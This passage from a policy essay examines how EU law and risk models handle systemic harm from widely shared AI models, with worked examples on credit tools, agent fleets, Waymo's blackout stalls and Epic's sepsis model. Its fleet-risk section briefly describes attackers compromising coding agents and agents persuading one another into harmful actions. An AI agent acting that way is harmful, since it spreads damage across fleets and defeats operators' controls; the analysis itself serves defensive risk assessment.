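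It is unclear whether reach alone would be enough, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Article 51 mentions impact as an alternative to capabilities, but Article 3(65) ties every systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues read the two articles together and conclude that such capabilities are always necessary. If they are right, the Commission couldn't designate a model with modest capabilities just because a million businesses used it, and the words "or an impact" would have little effect.

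A developer whose model has the status must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### When a risk is "specific" to advanced models

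Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of the word "specific". The strictest requires a whole category of risk to be unique to the most advanced models. That would exclude nearly everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. The loosest includes any risk from an ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if weaker models have it too. They would prefer this reading, but they think the Commission's guidelines rule it out. They settle on a third reading, in which a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

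That reading has odd results when a model is widely used. Suppose an old model and the newest one both give dangerously wrong medical advice once in 1,000 answers. The risk is no greater in the newest model, so it isn't systemic, even if hundreds of millions of people ask for advice every week. If the newest model improves to one in 2,000, the case for calling the risk systemic becomes weaker still, although growth in use could raise the total number of dangerous answers.

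Hacker and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which they call a "moving target". As better models appear, an older one stops being among the most advanced and may lose its status, even if people use it as before. In practice, the fixed threshold slows this, since a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to qualify until its developer persuades the Commission otherwise or the Commission changes the threshold.

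### The four risks in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk, "not AI systems", although developers must consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model. They must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
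- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this requirement will achieve much. The Code tells developers to consider discrimination and false outputs, among other things, but its detailed provisions cover the four named risks, three of which are similar to risks on California's list. So although the EU's definition is broad, in practice developers will probably spend most of their effort on the same dangers as in California.

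Measurements of the four risks also cover one model at a time. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They gave each model several altered versions of each item, including a simulated workplace task, and scored the answers for safety out of 100. The models scored 14 to 37 points lower when only the worst answer to each item counted than when all the answers were averaged, so an average can hide the failures an attacker would look for.

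Their dashboard can also combine a model's safety score s with a capability index c, using a weight w that the viewer chooses:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

A model with s = 80 and c = 50 scores about 63 if the two are weighted equally (w = 0.5). Like the capability scores described earlier, this score doesn't include exposure, and Emmerson and colleagues don't claim it is a complete measure of systemic risk.

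### High-risk uses

The Act has different rules for particular uses of AI. A system is high-risk if its purpose falls under one of eight sensitive areas in Annex III, such as employment, education or law enforcement, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The company that puts the system on the market, called the provider, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. Organisations that use the system, called deployers, have their own duties.

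The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. In the recitals of the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

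The AI Act would classify the three uses in the earlier example differently. Annex III lists credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026), so the bank's tool is high-risk if it evaluates individual people. The hospital's tool probably isn't, because Annex III doesn't mention discharge letters and software that only drafts them is unlikely to be a medical device. If so, the thousand hospitals that together harm about 500 patients a year would have no high-risk duties for the tool that causes the harm.

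For the power company, the answer depends on whether its tool is a "safety component". White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the amendments narrowed this term to exclude tools that only make work more efficient, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The rules would therefore cover a program that could leave a dangerous fault unrepaired, but not one that schedules routine maintenance.

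These rules cover small models that the systemic-risk rules don't, which is a considerable strength. However, the requirements don't depend on how widely a system is used, so a credit tool is subject to the same ones whether one bank uses it or 4,000 do.

### Platforms with 45 million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The DSA doesn't define systemic risk, but it lists four kinds that these companies must assess: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's wellbeing.

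Hacker and colleagues think the older DSA deals with systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Under the DSA, an old platform keeps its duties as long as it keeps its users, however primitive its technology. The AI Act also requires an effect on the EU market, unlike the DSA, and this can be difficult to show for harms such as discrimination. Hacker and colleagues argue that "market" in the AI Act should include the fundamental rights that EU law protects within it, but they would prefer to remove the requirement.

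They describe harm as spreading horizontally under the DSA, from user to user, and vertically under the AI Act, from a model to the products built on it. A model inside a large platform can spread harm in both ways. Their example is Grok, xAI's model, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Testing Grok alone would show that it could make such an image, but not how many people would ask for one on X or see the result. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a platform's DSA assessment covers the AI model built into it, unless significant other risks emerge. That presumption is sound only if the assessment examines the model and the platform together.

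The 2026 amendments dealt with such images more directly. From December 2, 2026, they prohibit AI systems intended to make these images, as well as systems that can foreseeably make them and lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies to models of any size, so regulators don't have to decide whether the risk is specific to advanced models.

### Suppliers that many banks share

EU financial law comes closest to treating shared dependence as a risk in its own right. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Firms submit these registers to their supervisors, who can compare them to see how many firms rely on the same supplier.

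The three European financial authorities then decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how a large failure of the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers need it for essential functions, and how easily they could replace it. Technical sophistication is not a criterion, so a simple database that nobody can replace may matter more than an advanced model with several good substitutes. In November 2025 the authorities published their first list of 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

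The authorities can inspect a critical supplier and make recommendations, but they can't order the supplier to follow them. As a last resort, national supervisors can require banks to stop using the supplier. DORA covers only the financial sector, and it deals with whether services keep running and stay secure. It does little to address a credit model that runs reliably but rejects the wrong people.

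### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't depend on advanced models. They draw four criteria from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems:

- **Scale:** the harm affects a large part of a system.
- **Collective harm:** the damage is more than the sum of what individuals suffer.
- **Irreversibility:** the harm may be hard or impossible to undo.
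- **Complexity:** connections let failures spread in ways that are difficult to predict.

They also distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise. At the single-model level, many organisations adopt one model and inherit its faults. This is almost the opposite of the single-model frame, which tests a model without considering how many organisations use it. At the multi-model level, different models fail together, perhaps because developers trained them on similar data. How often this happens is an empirical question. The model-platform level covers cases like Grok on X. The model-institution level covers AI used in courts, banks or police forces, such as software that sends officers back to the districts where past policing was heaviest.

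The levels overlap. For example, a credit model that many banks use belongs to both the single-model and the model-institution level. The levels are therefore more useful for checking whether an assessment has missed something than for classifying risks.

Discrimination is Hacker and colleagues' best example of a systemic risk. One biased answer isn't a systemic risk, but millions can keep a group out of jobs, housing and credit at once, and a later software update doesn't undo the harm. The DSA names discrimination explicitly. Under the AI Act, the question is again whether the risk is specific to advanced models, and the evidence is mixed. Some training methods reduce open bias in larger models, but one study they cite found that hidden bias grew with size in two model families.

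They conclude that large-scale discrimination still qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because the most advanced models are the most widely used and trusted. I'm not sure this works as a reading of the Act, which requires the risk to be specific to capabilities, because wide use is a matter of reach. It works much better as an argument for changing the Act.

False outputs, or "hallucinations", are harder to fit into the law because they tend to become rarer as models improve, so the risk is hardly specific to strong models. Hacker and colleagues cite a study by Chelli and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. The best counter-argument is that advanced models make mistakes in more convincing prose, with references that look real, so people are more likely to act on them. The DSA applies only when a large platform or search engine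 shows the false output, for instance a wrong voting date.

In their own framework, false outputs become systemic when they damage trust in shared sources of information. They mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected with the murder of children. This seriously harmed him, but it might not be systemic if such cases are rare.

The framework doesn't specify how many of the four criteria a risk must meet, or how large "large" is. Two regulators could therefore disagree about whether case A from California's law, with 100 unrelated deaths a year across 1,000 deployments, is a systemic risk. Death is irreversible and the scale may be sufficient, but the total harm is just the sum of the individual harms, and no failure spreads.

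### A small credit model at 4,000 banks

Suppose a company trains a language model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and builds a credit tool on it. It sells the tool to 4,000 banks, each of which uses it for 2,500 loan applications a year. In 1% of applications, the tool rejects someone who would have repaid. Each bank then turns away 25 good customers a year, for a total of 100,000 across all the banks.

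The shared model also affects which applicants are wrongly rejected. If three banks each made this error for one applicant in 100, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three would wrongly reject the same applicant would be one in a million. If they use the same tool on the same information, the chance is still one in 100. The applicant can't escape the error by going to another bank, which is the kind of collective harm Hacker and colleagues have in mind.

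Under the systemic-risk rules, the company has no special duties by default. Its model counts as general-purpose under the Commission's rule of thumb (10^23 operations and the ability to generate language or images), but it falls below the higher threshold for systemic risk and has fewer than 10,000 business users. The Commission could still try to designate the model as posing systemic risk. It could not do so if the company had used an ordinary statistical scoring formula instead, because the formula isn't a general-purpose model.

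From December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to all 4,000 deployments if the tool is new or its design changes significantly. The company must manage the tool's risks. Each bank must assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains, but nobody has to combine the 4,000 assessments.

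The company comes closest to knowing the total, because the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. But a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the 100,000 wrongful rejections don't appear in the repayment data. The company would have to look for them, for example by having banks approve a small random sample of rejected applicants.

Supervision is divided too. Since the amendments, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so it would probably supervise this company. It wouldn't supervise the banks as users. If the company had built its tool on somebody else's model, national authorities would normally supervise the company as well as the banks.

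The DSA doesn't apply, because the tool is neither a platform nor a search engine. DORA applies to the banks, and supervisors could learn from their registers that 4,000 banks depend on one small company. They could then plan for an outage, but they still wouldn't know about the wrongful rejections.

If the customers were hospitals and the tool sorted emergency patients by urgency, there would be no DORA registers. The tool would still be high-risk, but if it were part of a medical device, national authorities would take over the AI Office's special role.

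The total is even harder to find if ten companies adapt the same freely available model and each sells a tool to 400 banks. Each company monitors at most a tenth of the deployments. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most of the ten would therefore have duties for their own tools but none for the shared model. The original developer, whose model is below the systemic-risk threshold, wouldn't have to assess what the ten companies' customers have in common.

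### The case for the compute threshold

10^25 operations is still a reasonable threshold for deciding who must test for dangerous capabilities. A developer can calculate the figure before training ends, whereas nobody knows a model's reach until after its release. The figure is also hard to dispute, and the threshold spares most small companies an expensive process. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold can object, and the Commission can try to designate a dangerous model below it.

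Hacker and colleagues accept much of this. They don't object to a clear threshold for the heaviest duties, whether it is based on computation, test results or company size. But they criticize the AI Act for putting the threshold into the definition of systemic risk, as if smaller models couldn't cause it at all. A legislature can reasonably decide to regulate only some of the models that pose a risk, but it should say so.

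A broader definition would be harder to enforce. Hacker and colleagues discuss critics of the DSA who warn that its open list leaves the meaning of systemic risk to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario add that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can model the same risk in incompatible ways, with no principled method for choosing between them. A company facing a fine could fairly ask which model it had to follow. The four criteria would be hard to enforce for the same reasons unless a regulator quantified them.

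I think the critics are right about penalties, but regulators can collect information without first agreeing on a definition. DORA's registers record who depends on whom, and no one has to decide beforehand whether the dependence is harmful. The AI Act's database already lists high-risk products, but private companies that use those products generally don't have to register. If each provider also listed how many customers it has and how many decisions its system makes each year, regulators could at least see when a small credit tool handles ten million applications.

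## Fleets that share one model

A regulator could use a register to count deployments, but the chance of a very bad year also depends on how often they fail together. A faulty update that stops every system on the same morning is easy to notice. Suppose instead that a bank, a hospital and a power company share a model, and an update makes it read 03/04 as 3 April rather than 4 March. The bank misjudges how late a customer's payment was, the hospital sends a letter with the wrong date for a follow-up visit, and the power company schedules a repair a month late. Each organisation would see only its own mistake and have no obvious reason to call the other two.

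Deployments that share weights may also depend on the same servers, safety filters and update schedule. They may also receive the same unusual input on the same day, for example, when the power fails across a city.

### Correlation and the size of a fleet

Correlation, written r, measures how closely the harm from two deployments rises and falls together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose N deployments each cause harm that varies from year to year with variance s², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of the average harm per deployment is then:

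s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

The formula follows from the variance of the total harm across all N deployments. The individual variances contribute Ns² to it, and the covariances of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contribute N(N − 1)rs². The average is the total divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by N².

If r is zero, the variance of the average is s²/N, so a large enough fleet has an almost constant average. With r = 0.1, the variance is 0.19s² for 10 deployments and about 0.101s² for 1,000, which is about the same as for 10 independent deployments. It never falls below 0.1s², however large the fleet.

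Using a single r is a simplification, since two hospitals probably have more in common than a hospital and a bank. When the deployments have equal variances, the formula still works if r is the average correlation over all pairs. A more serious limitation is that the variance doesn't show whether harm comes from many moderately bad years or from one disastrous year in a million.

### The beta-factor model

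Nuclear engineers have long dealt with shared failures because reactors rely on backup equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines common-cause failures as multiple failures with a shared root cause. Most safety assessments at the time had found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of reactor core damage.

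The beta-factor model is a simple way to include common-cause failures. It attributes a share β (beta) of each component's probability of failure to causes that disable every component in the group at once, and the remaining 1 − β to causes that disable only that component.

If two backup pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. If β is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a common cause, that cause disables both pumps once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often. A third identical pump hardly helps, because the common cause disables it too.

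The IAEA advises engineers to find groups of components that might fail together by looking for a common design, manufacturer, location or maintenance procedure. They can start with a cautious β, such as 0.1, and then study the groups that most affect the result. Fully diverse components normally need no such analysis, but the guide warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. Two hospitals that buy models from rival companies have the same problem if both models look up doses in the same drug database. Separately developed models can also make the same mistakes, so a different brand name is weak evidence that two models will fail independently.

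### Ten thousand deployments and one shared cause

Suppose 10,000 AI deployments each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given year. On average, one fails each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that 50 or more fail in the same year is below one in 10^64.

Suppose instead that 1% of each deployment's risk comes from a shared cause that makes all 10,000 fail together. The probability of that happening in a given year is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. The average is still one failure a year, with 0.99 from separate failures and 0.01 from the shared cause.

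In this example the correlation between two deployments is also about 0.01. The correlation formula then gives a variance of about 101 for the total number of failures, compared with 1 for the independent fleet. Nearly all of the difference comes from a fleet-wide failure that the operator will probably never see. Even ten years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above about one in four. The fleet's record therefore contains almost no information about shared causes, and the operator has to search for them directly.

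Whether one in a million is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does. If each failure killed one person, the fleet would be exactly at HSE's limit for large accidents, which would allow 10,000 deaths once in a million years. With β = 0.1, the fleet would exceed that limit tenfold, although it would still average one death a year.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause affects either every deployment or none. The IAEA recommends more general models that also allow for failures of only two or three components out of four, and warns that leaving these out leads to underestimating the frequency of accidents. An AI update might similarly break only the deployments that handle Spanish text. A shared cause that affected a random 1,000 of the 10,000 deployments would have to occur once in 100,000 years to account for the same 1% of each deployment's risk.

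### The floor on tail loss

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board apply this kind of reasoning to fleets of AI agents. They describe the work as preliminary and the views as their own, not the Federal Reserve's. Their numbers are illustrative. They use simulations to check their algebra, so a close match between the two is not evidence about how real fleets behave.

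The paper measures tail risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases (for example, the worst 5%). In its main example, an agent's own mistakes cause an average harm of 0.15, in arbitrary units. A shared shock, which has a 3% probability, adds 1 to the harm from every agent. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.18.

In a very large fleet, individual mistakes average out to almost exactly 0.15, but the shared shock doesn't average out. It occurs in 3% of all cases, which make up three-fifths of the worst 5%, so the average harm in the worst 5% is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a fleet of 2,048 agents and got 0.752. Adding more agents can't bring the figure below 0.75, whereas without the shared shock it would fall towards 0.15.

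The general formula for the floor is μ + Mp/(1 − τ), where μ is the average harm from individual mistakes, M is the size of the shock, p is its probability, and τ is the tail level (0.95 in the example). It holds when p is no greater than 1 − τ.

The floor can be misleadingly low if the shock is very rare. In the fleet of 10,000 deployments, the shared cause adds only 0.2 failures to the average of the worst 5% of years, because nearly all of those years have no shared failure. In the worst year in a million, it adds 10,000. A supervisor who uses expected shortfall therefore has to decide how rare a disaster to look for before calculating it.

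### How faults spread between agents

A fault can also start in one agent and spread to others. For example, an attacker might take over a coding agent and find a password that gives access to ten more agents. Whether the attack dies out or reaches most of the fleet depends on the branching ratio, which is the average number of further agents compromised through each compromised agent.

The branching ratio is the average number of connections per agent multiplied by the probability that the fault crosses a connection. With ten connections and a probability of 0.08, it is 0.8, and an outbreak reaches about five agents on average before it ends. With a probability of 0.2, the ratio is 2. Some outbreaks still end early, but one that takes off reaches about 80% of the fleet. Above a ratio of 1, the fraction S that a large outbreak reaches is the positive solution of:

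S = 1 − e^(−bS)

where b is the branching ratio. Below 1 there is no positive solution, so in a very large fleet an outbreak stays a negligible fraction of the total.

This result assumes a random network in which no agent has far more connections than the rest. Real fleets often have hubs, such as a password store that every agent uses, and a fault can spread through a hub even when the average agent has few connections. Nagaraj and Lee expect other networks to have a threshold too, but not necessarily at the same value.

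### Segmentation and heterogeneity

An operator can divide the fleet into isolated segments with separate passwords and tools, so that a fault can't leave the segment where it started. At a branching ratio of 2, splitting the fleet into 16 equal segments reduces the largest outbreak from about 80% of the fleet to 5%. This works well for accidents, but an attacker who can break into all 16 segments separately can still affect about 80% of the fleet.

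Using several models makes a fault less likely to cross a connection, because an exploit written for one model may fail against another. If the probability of spread falls from 0.2 to 0.09, the branching ratio falls from 2 to 0.9 and large outbreaks stop.

Isolating segments does not protect them from a shared shock, though. Sixteen segments that receive the same faulty update at the same time all fail, as computers at unconnected companies did in July 2024 after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

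Using different models can help here as well. Suppose the 10,000 deployments are split evenly among five unrelated models, each with its own one-in-a-million chance of a shared failure. The average number of failures stays the same. A shared failure becomes five times as likely but affects only 2,000 deployments, and the five groups would almost never all fail in the same year. The variance of the yearly number of failures falls from about 101 to about 21. But somebody must now test and secure five models, and an operator with a fixed budget may do each job less thoroughly.

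A fleet's harm might still be unpredictable even if every agent runs on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that share no model, prompt or tool but respond to one another, so that each adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own. Because these responses feed back, the fleet's average harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 under stress, individual harm of 0.15 becomes 0.167 when conditions are calm and 0.375 when they are stressed. With a 3% chance of stress, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases is 0.292, compared with 0.173 overall.

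This argument depends on agents copying each other more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. The evidence they cite on copying in general is mixed. In a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for human professionals. But when told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. Trading systems may also respond to one another through market prices without exchanging messages.

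When agents exchange messages, a compromised agent might also persuade another to do something harmful by making the request look authorised. If passwords and shared tools give a branching ratio of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, enough for an outbreak to reach 31% of the fleet. An audit that checked only the technical connections would miss this risk. The ratios can be added only if a persuaded agent then spreads the fault by both routes. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, both ratios are below 1 and there is no large outbreak.

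### Actions that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee find a floor for irreversible actions too, such as deleting the only copy of a database. In their example, each agent has a 1% chance of taking such an action in normal conditions and a 50% chance during a shared shock. If the shock again has a 3% chance of occurring, average harm in the worst 5% of cases is 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.6 = 0.304.

An operator can lower this figure by removing the permission for the action or by reducing the fraction of agents exposed to the shock. Halving the exposed fraction lowers it to 0.157, and so does preventing half of the extra failures in every exposed agent. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection can't lower the floor.

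That conclusion assumes that detection comes only after the action, and it relies on a model that leaves out time. In a real fleet, the deletions might happen over several hours. A monitor that caught the first ten could alert the operator to stop the remaining agents, even though it couldn't restore those ten databases. The conclusion is much stronger for a shock that makes every agent act within seconds.

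### Software agents and hospital triage

Two of the monograph's examples show that these mechanisms matter more in some fleets than in others. The first is a group of agents that write, merge and deploy code using the same model and development tools. A poisoned software package or a bad model update could impair all of them at once, and shared passwords could let an attack spread from one agent to another. Nagaraj and Lee recommend releasing updates to a few agents first, giving each segment its own passwords, and removing permission for destructive operations from agents that don't need it. Rolling back a faulty release can end an outage, but it can't restore a deleted database.

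The second fleet consists of assistants that help hospitals decide which patients need attention first. They share a clinical model but have little direct contact, so faults hardly spread between them. The larger danger is an update that makes the model less accurate everywhere, or a disease that starts to present in an unfamiliar way. Adding assistants doesn't protect against either. For the most urgent patients, Nagaraj and Lee recommend requiring a human decision before the hospital acts on an assistant's advice.

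Human approval can also fall short under stress. Another part of the model compares the harm that agents could do with the harm that controls could contain, and both amounts change in a crisis. Suppose an agent can do 1 unit of harm and its controls can contain 1.5. On an ordinary day, only 30% of the possible harm is active and the controls work fully, which leaves a safe margin of 1.2. In a crisis, the potential harm rises to 2.2 while the controls work at 40%, so they contain just 0.6 and fall short by 1.6. For example, a hospital could have enough doctors to check every recommendation in a normal week but far too few in an epidemic.

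### Waymo's cars in a blackout

Something similar happened to robotaxis in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets, all with the same driving system. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars stopped mid-ride across the city. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

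According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement issued three days later, the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. On the day the lights failed, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. But in some cases a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to continue, and waits for the answer.

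Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. The first lights went out around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, and the remote workers fell behind. Some cars waited at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

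The filing lists 1,593 stops that met the California regulator's definition, meaning that a car stopped for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself, and workers retrieved the rest by hand. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Only 829 were in the area, so this must be the number of stops, with some cars stopping more than once. The authority counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage.

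The stalled cars disrupted emergency services more seriously than the number of retrievals suggests. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative, at a conference with the regulator on January 9, acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders. Waymo's later filing mentions two cars that first responders moved themselves. City officials gave more details at a hearing in March. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes video from the hearing that showed fire trucks and city buses stuck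 behind the cars.

### Why the requests piled up

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. They had worked in smaller outages, so the company had little warning of what would happen in a large one.

The arithmetic of queues explains how this is possible. Suppose, for illustration, that remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If the cars' requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in the same minute about once in ten hours, and the workers soon catch up. If a blackout raises the rate to 25, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. If the blackout had raised the rate only to 19, the delays would have been barely noticeable.

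The engineer Philip Koopman made the same point about the San Francisco stoppage in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He explained that developers often program autonomous systems to stop and ask for help when uncertain, but that too many cars needed help at once.

The shared cause was therefore a combination of three things: the blackout created the same difficult input for many cars, they all followed the same rule to wait, and they all depended on the same group of remote workers. The rule may have prevented some collisions at dark intersections, but it also led to blocked roads. Requiring a human decision in hospital triage risks a similar backup.

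The robotaxis also blocked each other, as shown in images that Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, commented on. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent.

According to Waymo's filing, an alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there more context and reduces the number of requests. The company told city officials that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

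The alert, a form of detection, is useful here because the backlog took time to build and a stopped car can start driving again. A model of sudden, irreversible harm doesn't cover this kind of case.

The regulator had also asked whether other companies' robotaxis stopped during the blackout. Waymo didn't answer that question in its filing, so the filing can't show whether a different driving system would have done better on the same streets.

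### What an average crash rate misses

Waymo says in its statement that its cars have driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver and that its record improves road safety. Even if both claims are true, a crash rate would not have revealed this problem, because it counts collisions per mile and a car standing still at an intersection adds no collisions of its own. Waiting for confirmation might even lower the rate.

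Counting stops as well would not have helped much if the regulator had looked only at the average. The 1,593 stops happened in part of one city within 11 hours, but averaged over 100 million miles they come to one every 63,000 miles, which sounds rare.

A test of one car has the same weakness. If a tester sends a single car to a dark traffic light on a quiet afternoon, a remote worker answers promptly and the car continues. Ten thousand such tests, run one after another, would give excellent results. To find the problem, Waymo would have had to simulate hundreds of cars at dark lights at the same time, with no more remote workers than it had.

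A better statistic would be how often N or more cars are stopped at once, which is the F-N curve with stopped cars in place of deaths. Frequent stops of one or two cars are a nuisance, but on the rare occasions when several hundred stop together, they can block the route to a fire. Regulators could ask for these frequencies alongside the crash rate, since a fleet can be safer than human drivers on ordinary days and still cause a dangerous jam in an emergency.

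### What to test once and what to test everywhere

The single-model frame fits what all the deployments share. If an update makes a model misread dates, one test before release can find the error for the bank, the hospital and the power company, and one correction can fix it for all three. This is an advantage of sharing a system. Waymo could give its whole fleet better information about blackouts, whereas a city can't retrain all its human drivers in a few weeks.

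Releasing an update in stages adds protection. Suppose a developer first sends an update to 100 of 10,000 deployments, and it has a fault that would show up in 2% of them within a week. The developer has about an 87% chance of seeing the fault at least once that week, while the other 9,900 deployments are still on the old version. A staged release works poorly for a fault that needs a rare trigger. A hundred robotaxis with Waymo's old confirmation rule could have driven for months without trouble as long as the power stayed on.

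The frame doesn't fit the parts that differ between organisations. A test of the model would give the same rate of date errors for the bank and the power company. But a credit officer might notice the mistake at the bank, while the power company's tool acts on its own. If the hospital later stops requiring a doctor's signature, its risk rises even though the model is the same. Each organisation therefore has to check its own tools, permissions and staffing, and recheck them when they change.

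Nagaraj and Lee recommend connecting the two kinds of test with a register of the models, prompts, tools and passwords that agents share. An operator should recheck the whole fleet when there is a new version of the shared model. When adding up the risk, the operator should count a shared shock in full and average out only independent failures. This advice is sound, but it doesn't supply the probability of the shock. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none, and suggest trying a range of assumed probabilities instead of relying on one estimate.

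Waymo needed to test its confirmation rule across the whole fleet. Every car had the same rule, but its safety depended on how many cars might request help at once and how many people were available to answer. CBT News reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles is developing standards for those who run fleets remotely. But at the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars. Without that ratio, city officials can't estimate how large a blackout would overwhelm the workers again.

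## Sepsis prediction software in different hospitals

Waymo operates all its own cars, so it could list every stop from the blackout in one filing. Nobody can easily do the same for hospital software, because each hospital runs it on its own patients and keeps its own records. Programs that predict sepsis are a well-documented example. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

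Epic Systems, whose software stores the records of more than 325 million patients, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Version 1 was a simple statistical formula. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and sent an alert if the score passed a threshold.

### The first version

A common measure of such a model is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

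*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was only 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, it detected 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It also flagged 6,128 hospitalisations without sepsis, about seven false alarms for each correct one.

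Part of the gap probably came from how Epic defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* reports that the model did no better than chance in a later Michigan study that used only data from before patients had tests or treatment.

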